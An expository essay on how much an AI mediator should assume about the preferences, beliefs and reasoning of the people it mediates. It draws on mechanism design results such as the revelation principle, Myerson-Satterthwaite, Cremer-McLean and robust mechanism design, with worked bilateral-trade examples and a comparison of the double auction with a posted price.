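# How much an AI mediator should assume about the people it mediates

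## What a mediator does and what it can assume

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that helps people whose interests partly conflict turn what they know and want into a joint outcome, such as a sale, a settlement or a division of shared money. The idea belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics about choosing rules for people who have private information and their own goals. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in the 1960s and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) describes an institution in which everyone communicates separately and confidentially with a "trustworthy central mediator". Each person reports what they privately know, and the mediator then recommends to each what to do.

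For decades, the mediator appeared mostly in proofs. These usually start from fixed assumptions about what people want, what they believe about each other, and how well they reason. AI systems now do parts of the mediator's job with real people, so their designers have to choose these assumptions. Strong assumptions allow rules that perform better when the assumptions hold but can fail badly when they do not.

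### AI mediation in 2026

AI mediation is growing but is not yet the norm, according to Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, and much of it consists of chatbots that help a human mediator. Researchers have also tested AI as the mediator. In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a refund dispute with an angry buyer, played by a language model. The disputes had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI stepped in, but not after the humans did. Talks broke down 47% of the time with the AI, 58% with a human and 54% with no mediator, but the sample is small enough that the AI's lower rate could easily be due to chance.

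Other systems work before the talks, or with more than two people. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports two studies of a roommate conflict in which people rated their preparation with an AI about as highly as others rated theirs with a professional mediator. For group decisions, *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) presents a language model that learns to facilitate tasks with several parties, and the Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might endorse.

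All of these sit between the parties. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* distinguishes that position from three others, including that of an AI agent that bargains for one person and is therefore a participant in the negotiation.

### Advice and binding rules

The mediator in the refund experiment could only talk. It could suggest that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund, but either side could ignore the suggestion or walk out. Other mediators fix in advance how the parties' choices determine the outcome. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz use a small game to show how the two kinds differ.

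Two firms must each choose whether their negotiating software will communicate in free-form language or structured messages. If both pick free-form, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both pick structured, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they pick differently, each loses 2. A mediator that gives advice can toss a fair coin and privately recommend the same format to both. Each firm then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation as long as it expects the other to follow. A mediator with power over payments can instead promise 8 to any firm that picks free-form while the other picks structured. Free-form is then better for each firm whatever the other picks, so both pick it and the mediator never has to pay.

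Unlike the payment rule, the advice therefore depends on what each firm believes about the other. But the second firm does worse under the payment rule, which can't be seen from the total. It gets 3 every time, whereas the coin would have given it 4 on average.

Binding rules were used in real disputes before language models were. LawNext (2005) described a website, The Courthouse Steps, where each side could enter an offer that the other could not see. If both sides had agreed to split the difference, the software settled the case at the midpoint. Law Gazette later reported that a blind-bidding tool, SmartsettleONE, settled a claim for about £2,000 in unpaid course fees within an hour, after telephone mediation had failed.

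The best-known current attempt to involve a language model in binding decisions is an arbitrator, whose awards the parties must accept. The system described in the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) handles construction disputes between two parties who opt in. The parties check its account of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then revises the result if necessary and issues the award. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not yet produced an award by March 2026. The association also sells an advisory simulator built on the same system, which gives one party "informational, non-binding insights" into how a case might go.

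On September 30, 2026, California's governor approved a law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), that forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The association had opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It is unclear how far the law permits a system whose output a human confirms.

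The harm from a mediator's bad assumptions depends on whether it makes suggestions or applies a binding rule. People can ignore a foolish suggestion, but they must accept the outcome of a binding rule. Their only defence then is to adjust what they report, which is behaviour that mechanism design studies.

### Types, mechanisms and equilibria

The vocabulary is small, and the notation here stays close to that of Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*.

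There are $n$ participants, numbered from 1 to $n$. Participant $i$'s *type*, written $\theta_i$, is $i$'s private information, such as how much the item is worth to $i$. A *mechanism* is a set of rules. It specifies the set $M_i$ of messages that each participant $i$ may send and a function $g$ that turns everyone's messages into an outcome, including payments. Participant $i$ gets utility $u_i(x,\theta_i)$ from outcome $x$. A *strategy* $s_i$ assigns a message to each type that $i$ might have. The subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$".

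A *common prior* is a probability distribution $p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ over the participants' types that everyone, including the mediator, starts with. Everyone knows that everyone starts with $p$, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Each participant then learns their own type and updates their beliefs.

With a prior in place one can say what it means to play well on average. Strategies $s_1^*,\dots,s_n^*$ form a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if, for every participant $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every alternative message $m_i$,

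$$E\big[u_i(g(s_i^*(\theta_i),s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]\;\ge\;E\big[u_i(g(m_i,s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big].$$

In words, no one with correct beliefs about the others' types and strategies can do better on average by sending a different message. The average is taken over the others' types, using $p$.

A *dominant strategy* meets a much harder test. It is best whatever the others do:

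$$u_i(g(s_i(\theta_i),m_{-i}),\theta_i)\;\ge\;u_i(g(m_i,m_{-i}),\theta_i)\quad\text{for all } m_i \text{ and } m_{-i}.$$

The condition no longer includes an expectation, so it no longer depends on $p$. A participant who has a dominant strategy can still play it even if they are very wrong about everyone else.

In a *direct* mechanism the message is simply a reported type, which may be true or false. A direct mechanism is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, that is, if

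$$u_i(g(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\;\ge\;u_i(g(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)$$

for every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\theta_i'$ and every set of reports $\theta_{-i}$ from the others. A take-it-or-leave-it price that the mediator names in advance has this property: nobody gains by pretending to like a bad price or to dislike a good one. If honesty is best only on average, and only when the others are honest too, then truth-telling is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium and the mechanism is *incentive compatible* in the weaker, Bayesian sense.

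### The revelation principle

There are endless possible mechanisms, which can involve rounds of haggling, sealed envelopes or deadlines. The *revelation principle* narrows the search. If participants can reach an outcome in equilibrium under some set of rules, they can also reach it in equilibrium under a direct mechanism in which everyone tells the truth.

An example from Myerson shows why. An object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 20 or 100 dollars to the buyer. The four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. The mediator asks both for their values, lets them trade if the buyer's stated value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. This rule rewards lying, even though it looks fair. If the seller's value is 0 and the buyer is honest, a truthful seller gets 10 dollars half the time and 50 the other half, or 30 on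 average. A seller who claims 80 instead sells only when the buyer's value is 100, but gets 90 dollars then, or 45 on average.

Suppose the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest. This is an equilibrium. The seller does not want to change, as the calculation above shows. A buyer with value 100 pays 90 and gains 10, but would lose the sale by claiming 20.

The mediator can tell the lie in the seller's place by changing the rules so that any report from the seller counts as 80. The object now changes hands at 90 whenever the buyer reports 100, and otherwise not at all. The seller's report no longer affects anything, so the seller may as well be honest. The outcome in each of the four combinations is the same as before.

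The general argument works the same way. Given an equilibrium $s^*$ of a mechanism $g$, we can define a direct mechanism $f(\theta)=g(s^*(\theta))$, which computes the message each participant would have sent and then applies the old rules. If participant $i$ reports $\theta_i'$ instead of the truth, the result is what $i$ would have got under the old rules by behaving like type $\theta_i'$. That option was already open to $i$, and because $s^*$ is an equilibrium, it would not have made $i$ better off. The same argument works for dominant strategies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and several economists working independently with the extension to Bayes-Nash equilibrium later in the decade.

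The principle preserves outcomes but does not improve them. In the example, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 20 still fail to trade, although both could have gained. The principle does simplify the search for the best a mediator can achieve, which only needs to cover mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium.

The shortcut still depends on assumptions, though. To build $f$, the mediator has to know $s^*$, which is how people would have played. In the Bayesian version, this requires the right prior and participants who actually reach the equilibrium.

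### Preferences, beliefs and reasoning

Those assumptions concern people's *preferences* (what they want), their *beliefs* (what they think about each other's types and likely behaviour), and their *reasoning* (how well they get from their wants and beliefs to a choice). An assumption about any one of these can be false while those about the other two are true, as a repaired version of Myerson's trade shows.

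Call a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100 *eager*, and the other two types *reluctant*. Under the repaired rules, two eager traders deal at 50 and two reluctant ones do not deal. If exactly one is eager, they trade with probability 4/5, at the reluctant side's own value: 20 if the buyer is the reluctant one, 80 if the seller is. The random refusals look wasteful, but they do a job, since anyone who feigns reluctance now risks losing the sale. (Myerson works out that with these prices honesty survives as long as the probability is at most 5/6. Choosing 4/5 leaves a small margin.)

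An eager seller expects $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac45\cdot 20+\tfrac12\cdot 50=33$ dollars from being honest and $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac45\cdot 80=32$ dollars from claiming 80, so the seller does better by a dollar when honest. The buyer's case is symmetric. Together the two traders gain 33 dollars on average, out of a possible 35.

Now break one assumption at a time.

Suppose the seller thinks the buyer is eager with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.5. The seller now expects 36.40 from honesty and 38.40 from lying, and so lies, even though nothing is wrong with the seller's preferences or arithmetic. A leak would also lead the seller to lie, because a seller who found out that the buyer was eager would expect 64 from lying and 50 from honesty. Myerson's mediator therefore hears each side in confidence.

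Suppose instead that only the seller's preferences differ from what the mediator assumes. The seller has the right odds and calculates perfectly, but finds selling for 20 humiliating and would give up 10 dollars to avoid it. For this seller, the value of honesty falls to 29, while the value of lying stays at 32.

Or suppose the seller reasons badly. The seller cares only about money and knows the odds, but claims 80 because it is the highest price on the list, overlooking the sales this will lose. The lie is then simply a mistake, and it costs the seller a dollar on average.

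The mediator receives the same false report in all three cases. If eager sellers regularly misreport this way while buyers stay honest, the average gain in money drops from 33 to 24 dollars. The remedies differ, so a designer who sees only the false reports cannot tell which one to use. Publishing the true odds would help the seller with wrong beliefs, and a clearer explanation of the rules would help the one who reasoned badly. Neither would help the one who feels humiliated.

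Assumptions about people's preferences and beliefs can also fail in real disputes. In the refund experiment, Hale and Gratch asked the sellers to spread 100 points over the issues according to how much each mattered. On average, the sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the buyer's bad review removed, and the rest to their own review of the buyer and an apology. A mediator that assumed the dispute was about money would have misjudged more than half of what was at stake. Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem, because when the participants restated their preferences after the dispute, the new ranking correlated only moderately with the old one (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). As for beliefs, lawyers in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations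 of what their claims are worth. A mediator cannot usefully assume that two such clients on opposite sides share a prior.

Economists sort the problem in nearly the same way. In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks (2026) says a cautious designer might be unsure of the participants' information, the fundamentals that determine their preferences, and which equilibrium they will play. The first two correspond closely to beliefs and preferences. The third corresponds more loosely to reasoning, because people who settle on an unexpected equilibrium may still be reasoning flawlessly, while the seller dazzled by the top price is not playing an equilibrium at all. Brooks also warns against taking the common prior and equilibrium literally, and regards them as "loose metaphors" for forces that push people towards a shared understanding and towards their own interest. That seems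 sensible for an economist writing a model, but a mediator that sets binding rules has less freedom to treat these assumptions loosely, because its rules will contain definite numbers.

### One buyer, one seller and a benchmark of 1/6

When each side has only two possible values, a designer can fix a mechanism almost by hand. A trade in which values vary continuously is a better test, and economists have a standard example.

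A seller owns a single item that is worth $c$ to the seller and $v$ to a buyer, where $v$ and $c$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Only the buyer knows $v$, and only the seller knows $c$. If they trade at price $p$, the buyer gains $v-p$ and the seller gains $p-c$. If they do not trade, neither gains anything. Either may refuse a deal, and the mediator has no money of its own to add.

The two gains sum to $v-c$ at any price, because the price only affects how the total is divided. With $v=0.7$ and $c=0.4$, trading creates a total gain of 0.3. If the values were reversed, trading would cause a total loss of 0.3, so the item should stay where it is. The *gains from trade* are therefore $v-c$ if the item changes hands and zero otherwise, and the best possible rule is to trade exactly when $v$ is greater than $c$.

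To find what that rule yields on average, fix the buyer's value $v$ first. Trade should happen for costs from 0 up to $v$, so the average gain over all possible sellers is

$$\int_0^v (v-c)\,dc=\frac{v^2}{2}.$$

Averaging over all possible buyers then gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{v^2}{2}\,dv=\frac16.$$

The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost in half of all pairs, and the average gap in those pairs is 1/3, so the best possible rule creates an average gain of 1/6 per pair. If 1 stands for 600 dollars, that is 100 dollars per pair.

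This figure depends only on how values are distributed. It requires no assumption about how anyone behaves, because it is what an imaginary mediator who could read $v$ and $c$ directly would achieve. If a mediator without that information made every pair trade, it would create nothing on average, because the losses from bad trades would exactly cancel the gains from good ones. Forbidding trade would also create nothing. The whole 1/6 therefore comes from telling good trades from bad ones, and for that the mediator has to rely on a buyer who would like to seem less interested and a seller who would like to seem more attached. How much of the 1/6 can the mediator secure, and what does it have to assume about their preferences, beliefs and reasoning to do so?

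## Deciding whether to rely on what people believe about each other

A mediator that can count on a common prior can secure 27/32 of the 1/6, or about 84 of the 100 dollars, with a simple *double auction*. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, the item changes hands at the midpoint. The Courthouse Steps settled lawsuits in much the same way.

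Setting the price halfway between the buyer's and seller's figures rewards lying, as in Myerson's example. How far a buyer should underbid depends on what the seller is likely to ask, which depends on what the seller expects the buyer to bid.

### The double auction when beliefs are right

Suppose the buyer expects the ask to lie anywhere from some lowest figure $L$ upwards, with every ask in the range equally likely. Raising the bid $b$ a little then has two effects. The buyer also wins against asks just above $b$, and gains $v-b$ from each. But the price goes up by half the increase against every ask between $L$ and $b$. At the best bid the two effects balance:

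$$v-b=\frac{b-L}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{2v+L}{3}.$$

The seller's problem is the mirror image. If $H$ is the highest bid the seller expects, the best ask is $a=(2c+H)/3$.

In equilibrium both expectations have to be right. The lowest ask comes from a seller with cost 0, so $L=H/3$. The highest bid comes from a buyer with value 1, so $H=(2+L)/3$. Solving the pair gives $L=1/4$ and $H=3/4$, and therefore

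$$b(v)=\tfrac23 v+\tfrac1{12},\qquad a(c)=\tfrac23 c+\tfrac14.$$

Because $v$ and $c$ are uniform and both formulas are straight lines, bids and asks really do spread out evenly, as each side supposed. (Buyers with values below 1/4 would bid more than the item is worth to them, but no seller asks so little, so it does them no harm.)

The bid reaches the ask exactly when $v-c\ge 1/4$. With $v=0.7$ and $c=0.4$, the buyer bids 0.55, the seller asks about 0.52, and they trade. If the buyer's value were 0.6, the bid would be about 0.48 and the two would walk away from a gain of 0.2. For positive gaps $d=v-c$, the density of $d$ is $1-d$, so the average gain is

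$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,dd=\frac{9}{64}.$$

Trade takes place in 9/32 of all pairs, compared with half of them under the ideal rule.

Crawford (2015) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that this is only one of many equilibria of the same rules. If each side expects the other either to name 1/2 or to stay out, the best reply is to do the same, and the average gain is 1/8. If buyers expect every seller to ask 1 and sellers expect every buyer to bid 0, nobody trades. So traders average 9/64 only if they share the right expectations about each other's bidding as well as the right odds on each other's values. A mediator can sometimes help. Yan (2024) shows in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* that giving people noisy signals about each other's types can eliminate equilibria the designer does not want.

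### Why no other rules do better

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no budget-balanced, voluntary rules can recover the missing 5/192. Budget-balanced means that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Voluntary means that each trader, knowing their own value but not the other's, expects not to lose by taking part.

The revelation principle lets us consider only rules under which both traders are honest. A buyer whose value is slightly above $v$ could claim to have value $v$, and would then make the same deals as a buyer with that value but gain slightly more from each. To keep the higher-value buyer honest, the mediator has to leave them at least that much more than it leaves the buyer with value $v$. The same applies at each higher value, so every deal made by a buyer with value $v$ raises what the mediator must leave to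 all buyers with higher values, who make up a fraction $1-v$ of the total. Averaged over all buyers, the mediator therefore has to leave buyers $1-v$ for each deal. By the same argument, it has to leave sellers $c$.

A deal with gap $d$ thus creates $d$ and requires the mediator to leave $1-v+c=1-d$ with the traders. With no outside money, the average $d$ over all deals must be at least the average $1-d$, so the average gap must be at least 1/2. Under the ideal rule, the average gap is 1/3. Deals then create an average of 1/6 per pair, but the traders must be left with 1/3, so someone would have to provide a subsidy of 1/6, which equals the total gain from trade.

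Giving up the deals with the smallest gaps raises the average gap while losing the least value. If only pairs with a gap of at least $k$ trade, the average gap is $(1+2k)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $k=1/4$. The double auction's equilibrium has the same cutoff, so no budget-balanced, voluntary rules can create more value than it does, which is 9/64 on average.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's general theorem extends beyond the uniform distribution. They show that no such rules can achieve every worthwhile trade if the two values are independent, each has positive density over an interval, and the intervals overlap. The result can fail without those conditions. In their counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also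 become possible when people's willingness to pay depends on their wealth, which the standard model rules out. The double auction is optimal in the uniform case, but for most other distributions, Crawford notes, its equilibria fall short of the best available, so a designer would need to know the distribution to find better rules.

The calculation also assumes that the mediator wants the traders to gain. If it instead maximises its own profit, which is the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives, it will arrange only trades with a gap of at least 1/2. Total gains then fall to 1/12, and the mediator keeps half of them.

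### Charging people for their beliefs

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, traders learn nothing about each other's values from their own, but in practice people often do. A bidder who thinks a painting is a masterpiece has some reason to expect that others will too. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) gives the conditions under which a seller can use such links to earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value.

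Suppose the mediator works for a seller with one item and two buyers. The item is worth 1 or 2 to each buyer, with equal chances, and the two values match with probability $p>1/2$. The seller wants to sell to the buyer who values the item more, at a price equal to that buyer's value, and to toss a coin if the values match. The mediator can't simply ask the buyers for their values, because a buyer with value 2 gains by claiming 1. The rival has value 1 with probability $1-p$, and in that case the buyer who lies wins the coin toss half the time and pays 1 for something worth 2. The expected gain from lying is therefore $(1-p)/2$, whereas an honest buyer gains nothing because the price always equals the item's value to them.

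So the seller attaches a bet to every report of 1. The buyer wins $g$ if the other buyer also reports 1 and loses $gp/(1-p)$ if the other reports 2. To an honest low-value buyer the bet is fair:

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,\frac{gp}{1-p}=0.$$

A high-value buyer who claims 1 faces the opposite odds, because the rival is now probably high, and expects

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,\frac{gp}{1-p}=-\,g\,\frac{2p-1}{1-p}.$$

The lie stops paying once this loss is at least $(1-p)/2$, that is, once

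$$g\ \ge\ \frac{(1-p)^2}{2(2p-1)}.$$

Both buyers are then honest and agree to take part. Neither gains anything on average, and the seller collects the entire value of the item.

With $p=0.8$ the bets are small. The buyer can win 1/30, or about 0.033, and lose about 0.133. With $p=0.51$, when one buyer's value is barely informative about the other's, the possible gain $g$ is about 6.00 and the possible loss is about 6.25. A buyer who values the item at 1 would have to risk more than six times that amount for the right to bid. As $p$ approaches 1/2 the stakes grow without limit, and at exactly 1/2 no bet works. Few people would accept the larger bets. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), earlier work had shown that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount.

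Even the small bets are fragile. Take $p=0.8$ and a low-value buyer who thinks that the chance of a match is 0.7. To this buyer the bet is worth

$$0.7\cdot\tfrac1{30}-0.3\cdot\tfrac4{30}=-\tfrac1{60}.$$

An honest low-value buyer gains nothing from the auction to offset that loss, so the buyer refuses to take part. Raising the stakes only makes the bet worse for this buyer. A high-value buyer who also believes 0.7 does take part, but lies, because the buyer now expects the lie to gain 0.15 in the auction and lose only about 0.083 in the bet.

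A seller can allow for errors of this size if it knows that every buyer puts the chance of a match between 0.7 and 0.9. It can offer a bet that wins the buyer 0.1125 or loses them 0.2625. Even a low-value buyer who puts the chance at 0.7 will accept this bet, and it keeps all the high-value buyers honest. If the true chance is 0.8, low-value buyers now make an average of 0.0375 each. The seller collects about 1.56 of the 1.6 that the item is worth on average to whoever values it more. Without any bets, it would have to leave high-value buyers the 0.1 they could gain by lying, and would collect 1.5. So even approximate knowledge of beliefs lets the seller collect more here. The first version of the bet fails at the slightest error because it leaves the low-value buyer no margin.

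A strategy-proof auction can still depend on what buyers believe about each other. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. The seller can add a side payment that depends only on what the other buyer reports. With $p=0.8$, each buyer receives 1/15 if the other reports 1 and pays 4/15 if the other reports 2. Honesty remains dominant because no buyer can influence their own side payment, yet the seller again takes all the surplus. The decision to enter still depends on beliefs, and the low-value buyer who believes $p=0.7$ stays away as before. To be independent of beliefs, a mediator has to ensure that nobody can regret taking part, whatever the others turn out to be.

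Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, notes that the seller in such an auction must know how the values are distributed and be confident that the buyers know this too, and nothing more. A buyer who has overheard something about the other's value has different odds and may find the bet very attractive or very unattractive. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the weakness to the assumption that people's beliefs reveal their preferences. In the example, any buyer who thinks the other probably has a low value must have a low value themselves. If some high-value buyers held the same belief, they would also accept any bet that a low-value buyer would accept, and they could claim 1 and keep the gain.

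According to Carroll, nobody proposed these auctions for practical use. Cremer and McLean's result served more as a warning to theorists about what their assumptions allow. People's values are usually somewhat correlated, so the theory implies that such bets should be widespread, but Brooks observes that they don't appear in practice.

### Rules that work whatever people believe

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson complained that game theory assumes too much common knowledge. Wilson wrote that the theory is good at working out the consequences of trading rules because the rules presumably are common knowledge, but that one person's estimate of another's preferences is not. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) start from this passage and find the same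 worry in Hurwicz's 1972 work. They write that researchers had responded by simply insisting on simpler mechanisms or stronger forms of equilibrium, and they ask whether those stronger requirements follow from the worry itself.

Asking the question precisely requires splitting participant $i$'s type in two. The *payoff type* $\theta_i$ describes what affects the value of the outcomes. The *belief type* describes what $i$ thinks about the others, including what they think about $i$. Under a common prior, each payoff type usually comes with one belief. Without that link, a participant with any payoff type can hold any belief.

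The natural candidate for a rule that survives all this is one with an *ex post equilibrium*, in which nobody would want to change their report even after learning everyone's payoff type, provided the others were honest. For a direct mechanism $f$ the condition is

$$u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta)\;\ge\;u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta_i,\ \theta_i'\text{ and }\theta_{-i}.$$

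Here $\theta$ stands for everyone's payoff types together, because the others' information may affect what an outcome is worth to $i$. For example, a used car's value to a buyer depends partly on what the seller knows about the engine. Economists call such values *interdependent*. Values are *private* when each person's value depends only on their own type, as in the trade with uniform values, and the condition is then the same as strategy-proofness.

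If honesty is best in every case, it is also best on average, whatever weights a person's beliefs put on the cases. An ex post equilibrium therefore works under all beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, showed that the converse holds in what they call *separable* environments but not in general. In separable environments, if a mediator can reach its goal whatever people believe, then some rule with an ex post equilibrium also reaches it.

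An environment is separable if it meets three conditions:

- The outcome consists of a common part $\omega_0$, such as who gets the item, and a separate part $\omega_i$ for each participant, such as a payment.
- Each participant cares only about the common part and their own part.
- For every combination of payoff types, the mediator's goal fixes the common part completely. It may leave some freedom in the separate parts, but what it allows for one participant cannot depend on what another gets.

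To see why this is enough, suppose participant $i$ is certain that the others' types are $\theta_{-i}$. If the rules work under all beliefs, they work under this one, so there are payments that keep $i$ honest when the others' types are $\theta_{-i}$. The same is true for every possible $\theta_{-i}$ and every other participant. Because no one's payment restricts anyone else's, the mediator can combine all these payments into a single rule under which honesty is best in every case.

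A goal is always separable if it allows exactly one outcome, payments included, for each combination of types, or if it fixes the decision and leaves the payments completely free. The equivalence can fail when the mediator would accept several decisions, or when the payments must balance, because one person's payment then limits another's.

Carroll gives a small example of the first kind of failure, based on one of Bergemann and Morris's. In a version with everyday labels added, a mediator has to choose project A, B or C for two people and schedule it for the morning or the evening. The time should suit the second person, who is either a morning person or an evening person. The project should be C if the first person is cautious and either A or B if they are bold, with the mediator having no preference between those two.

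A bold first person gets 2 from A in the morning or B in the evening, $-1$ from A in the evening or B in the morning, and 0 from C. A cautious first person gets 1 from C and 0 from anything else. The second person always gains 1 from having the right time of day. A morning person also likes B better than A by 2, and an evening person likes A better than B by 2.

No strategy-proof rule achieves the mediator's goal. For a bold first person to be honest in every case, the rule must choose A when they are paired with a morning person and B when they are paired with an evening person. With the other choice, the bold person would get $-1$ and would rather claim to be cautious. But then a morning person paired with a bold one gets 1 from A in the morning by being honest, and 2 from B in the evening by claiming to be an evening person.

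The mediator can still succeed by letting the first person choose the project and the second person choose the time. The second person picks the time that suits them. A cautious first person picks C. A bold one picks A if a morning person seems more likely and B otherwise, and expects at least 1/2 either way. The result is acceptable under every belief, although which acceptable result occurs depends on what the first person believes. A designer who insists on strategy-proofness here gives up a goal that was within reach. (In some auctions, by contrast, Chung and Ely found that a seller worried about the worst possible beliefs can do no better than a strategy-proof rule.)

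### When each side's information matters to the other

Ex post equilibrium was meant to extend belief-free rules to interdependent values, but *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves a limit on how far it can. The result covers settings with interdependent values where people can make payments and each person's private information has more than one dimension. In almost all such settings, the only rules without lotteries that have an ex post equilibrium are constant ones, which choose the same decision whatever anyone reports.

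Each side in a lawsuit may know how strong its own evidence is, which affects what both sides can expect from a trial, and how badly it wants to avoid a trial, which concerns only that side. Suppose a mediator chooses between a settlement and a trial based on the two sides' reports of these things, and adjusts payments to keep them honest.

For any fixed report by the defendant, some reports by the plaintiff lead to a settlement and others to a trial. A plaintiff on the boundary between them must be indifferent between the two outcomes, since otherwise they could gain from a tiny lie. With the defendant's report fixed, the plaintiff's payment can depend only on whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the boundary must follow the plaintiff's own trade-off between strong evidence and dread of a trial. But the defendant must be indifferent at the same boundary, and weighs the plaintiff's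 information differently. The mediator can help by varying the defendant's payment with the plaintiff's report, but one schedule of payments has to work for every possible defendant. For almost all ways in which values can depend on information, no such schedule exists.

Knowing people's beliefs even roughly lets a mediator use some rules it otherwise could not. *Locally robust implementation and its limits* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2012) requires honesty to be best only for beliefs close to a known starting point. In one of its examples, a project is worth $\theta_1(3\theta_2-1)$ to the first person, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two people's signals, each between 0 and 1. The mediator wants to adopt the project whenever $\theta_1$ is high enough. If the first person knew that $\theta_2$ was 0, a higher $\theta_1$ would make the project worth less to them, and the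 rule would fail. But someone who thinks $\theta_2$ is roughly uniform expects $3\theta_2-1$ to be about 1/2, and a small error in that belief does not make the expected value negative.

With several dimensions, though, the impossibility returns for nearly all valuations, at least for rules that respond smoothly to what people report. Jehiel and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of condition involved. The requirement that the first person should on average want the project more when the signal is higher is an inequality, so if it holds by some margin, it still holds under small errors. Indifference along a boundary is an equation, and if it has to hold for a whole neighbourhood of beliefs, it has to hold in every case.

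The result has exceptions that a designer should check for. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that the proof needs at least two people to care about the choice between any two outcomes. This condition fails when a mediator sells an item to one of several bidders who care only about whether they get it themselves, because a losing bidder does not mind whether a rival wins or nobody does. Bikhchandani constructs a rule for this case that has an ex post equilibrium and responds to the bids, but the seller keeps the item whenever the two highest values are close. In a lawsuit, both sides care whether it settles, so this exception does not apply.

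Carroll notes that a mediator designing for ex post equilibrium with interdependent values must know exactly what kind of information people have about each other's stakes, though it doesn't need to know their beliefs. Outside the private-values case, Carroll finds it hard to think of many situations in which a designer would know what kind of information people have.

### What remains for the buyer and the seller

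These problems don't arise in the trade with uniform values, where each trader's value is a single number that matters only to that trader. If the mediator fixes both the decision and the price for every pair of reports, Bergemann and Morris's equivalence applies, so any rule that works under all beliefs must be strategy-proof.

*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) shows that this leaves essentially one kind of mechanism, the take-it-or-leave-it price, which economists call a *posted price*. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) lists the conditions for this result: honesty is each trader's best strategy whatever the others do, payments balance, and no trader ever ends up worse off than without the deal. The mediator may draw the price at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on what the traders report.

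When a trade takes place, the price the buyer pays cannot depend on the buyer's report, or the buyer would pick whichever report gave the lowest price. So it can depend only on the seller's report. By the same reasoning, what the seller receives can depend only on the buyer's report. But the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so the price can depend on neither report.

With a posted price $\pi$, a trade needs $v\ge\pi\ge c$, which happens with probability $\pi(1-\pi)$. The average buyer who accepts has value $(1+\pi)/2$ and the average seller who accepts has cost $\pi/2$, so the average gap is 1/2 and the average gain per pair is

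$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2}.$$

This is largest at $\pi=1/2$, where it equals 1/8, or 75 dollars. The three figures compare as follows.

| Rule | Which pairs trade | Average gain | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with values known | $v>c$ | 1/6 | 100 |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | $v-c\ge 1/4$ | 9/64 | about 84 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | $v\ge 1/2\ge c$ | 1/8 | 75 |

Not relying on the traders' beliefs at all costs about 9 dollars per pair. Some pairs that miss a deal in the double auction do trade at the posted price, such as $v=0.55$ with $c=0.45$. Others, such as $v=0.9$ with $c=0.6$, trade only in the double auction, because the posted price is outside the range that suits both traders.

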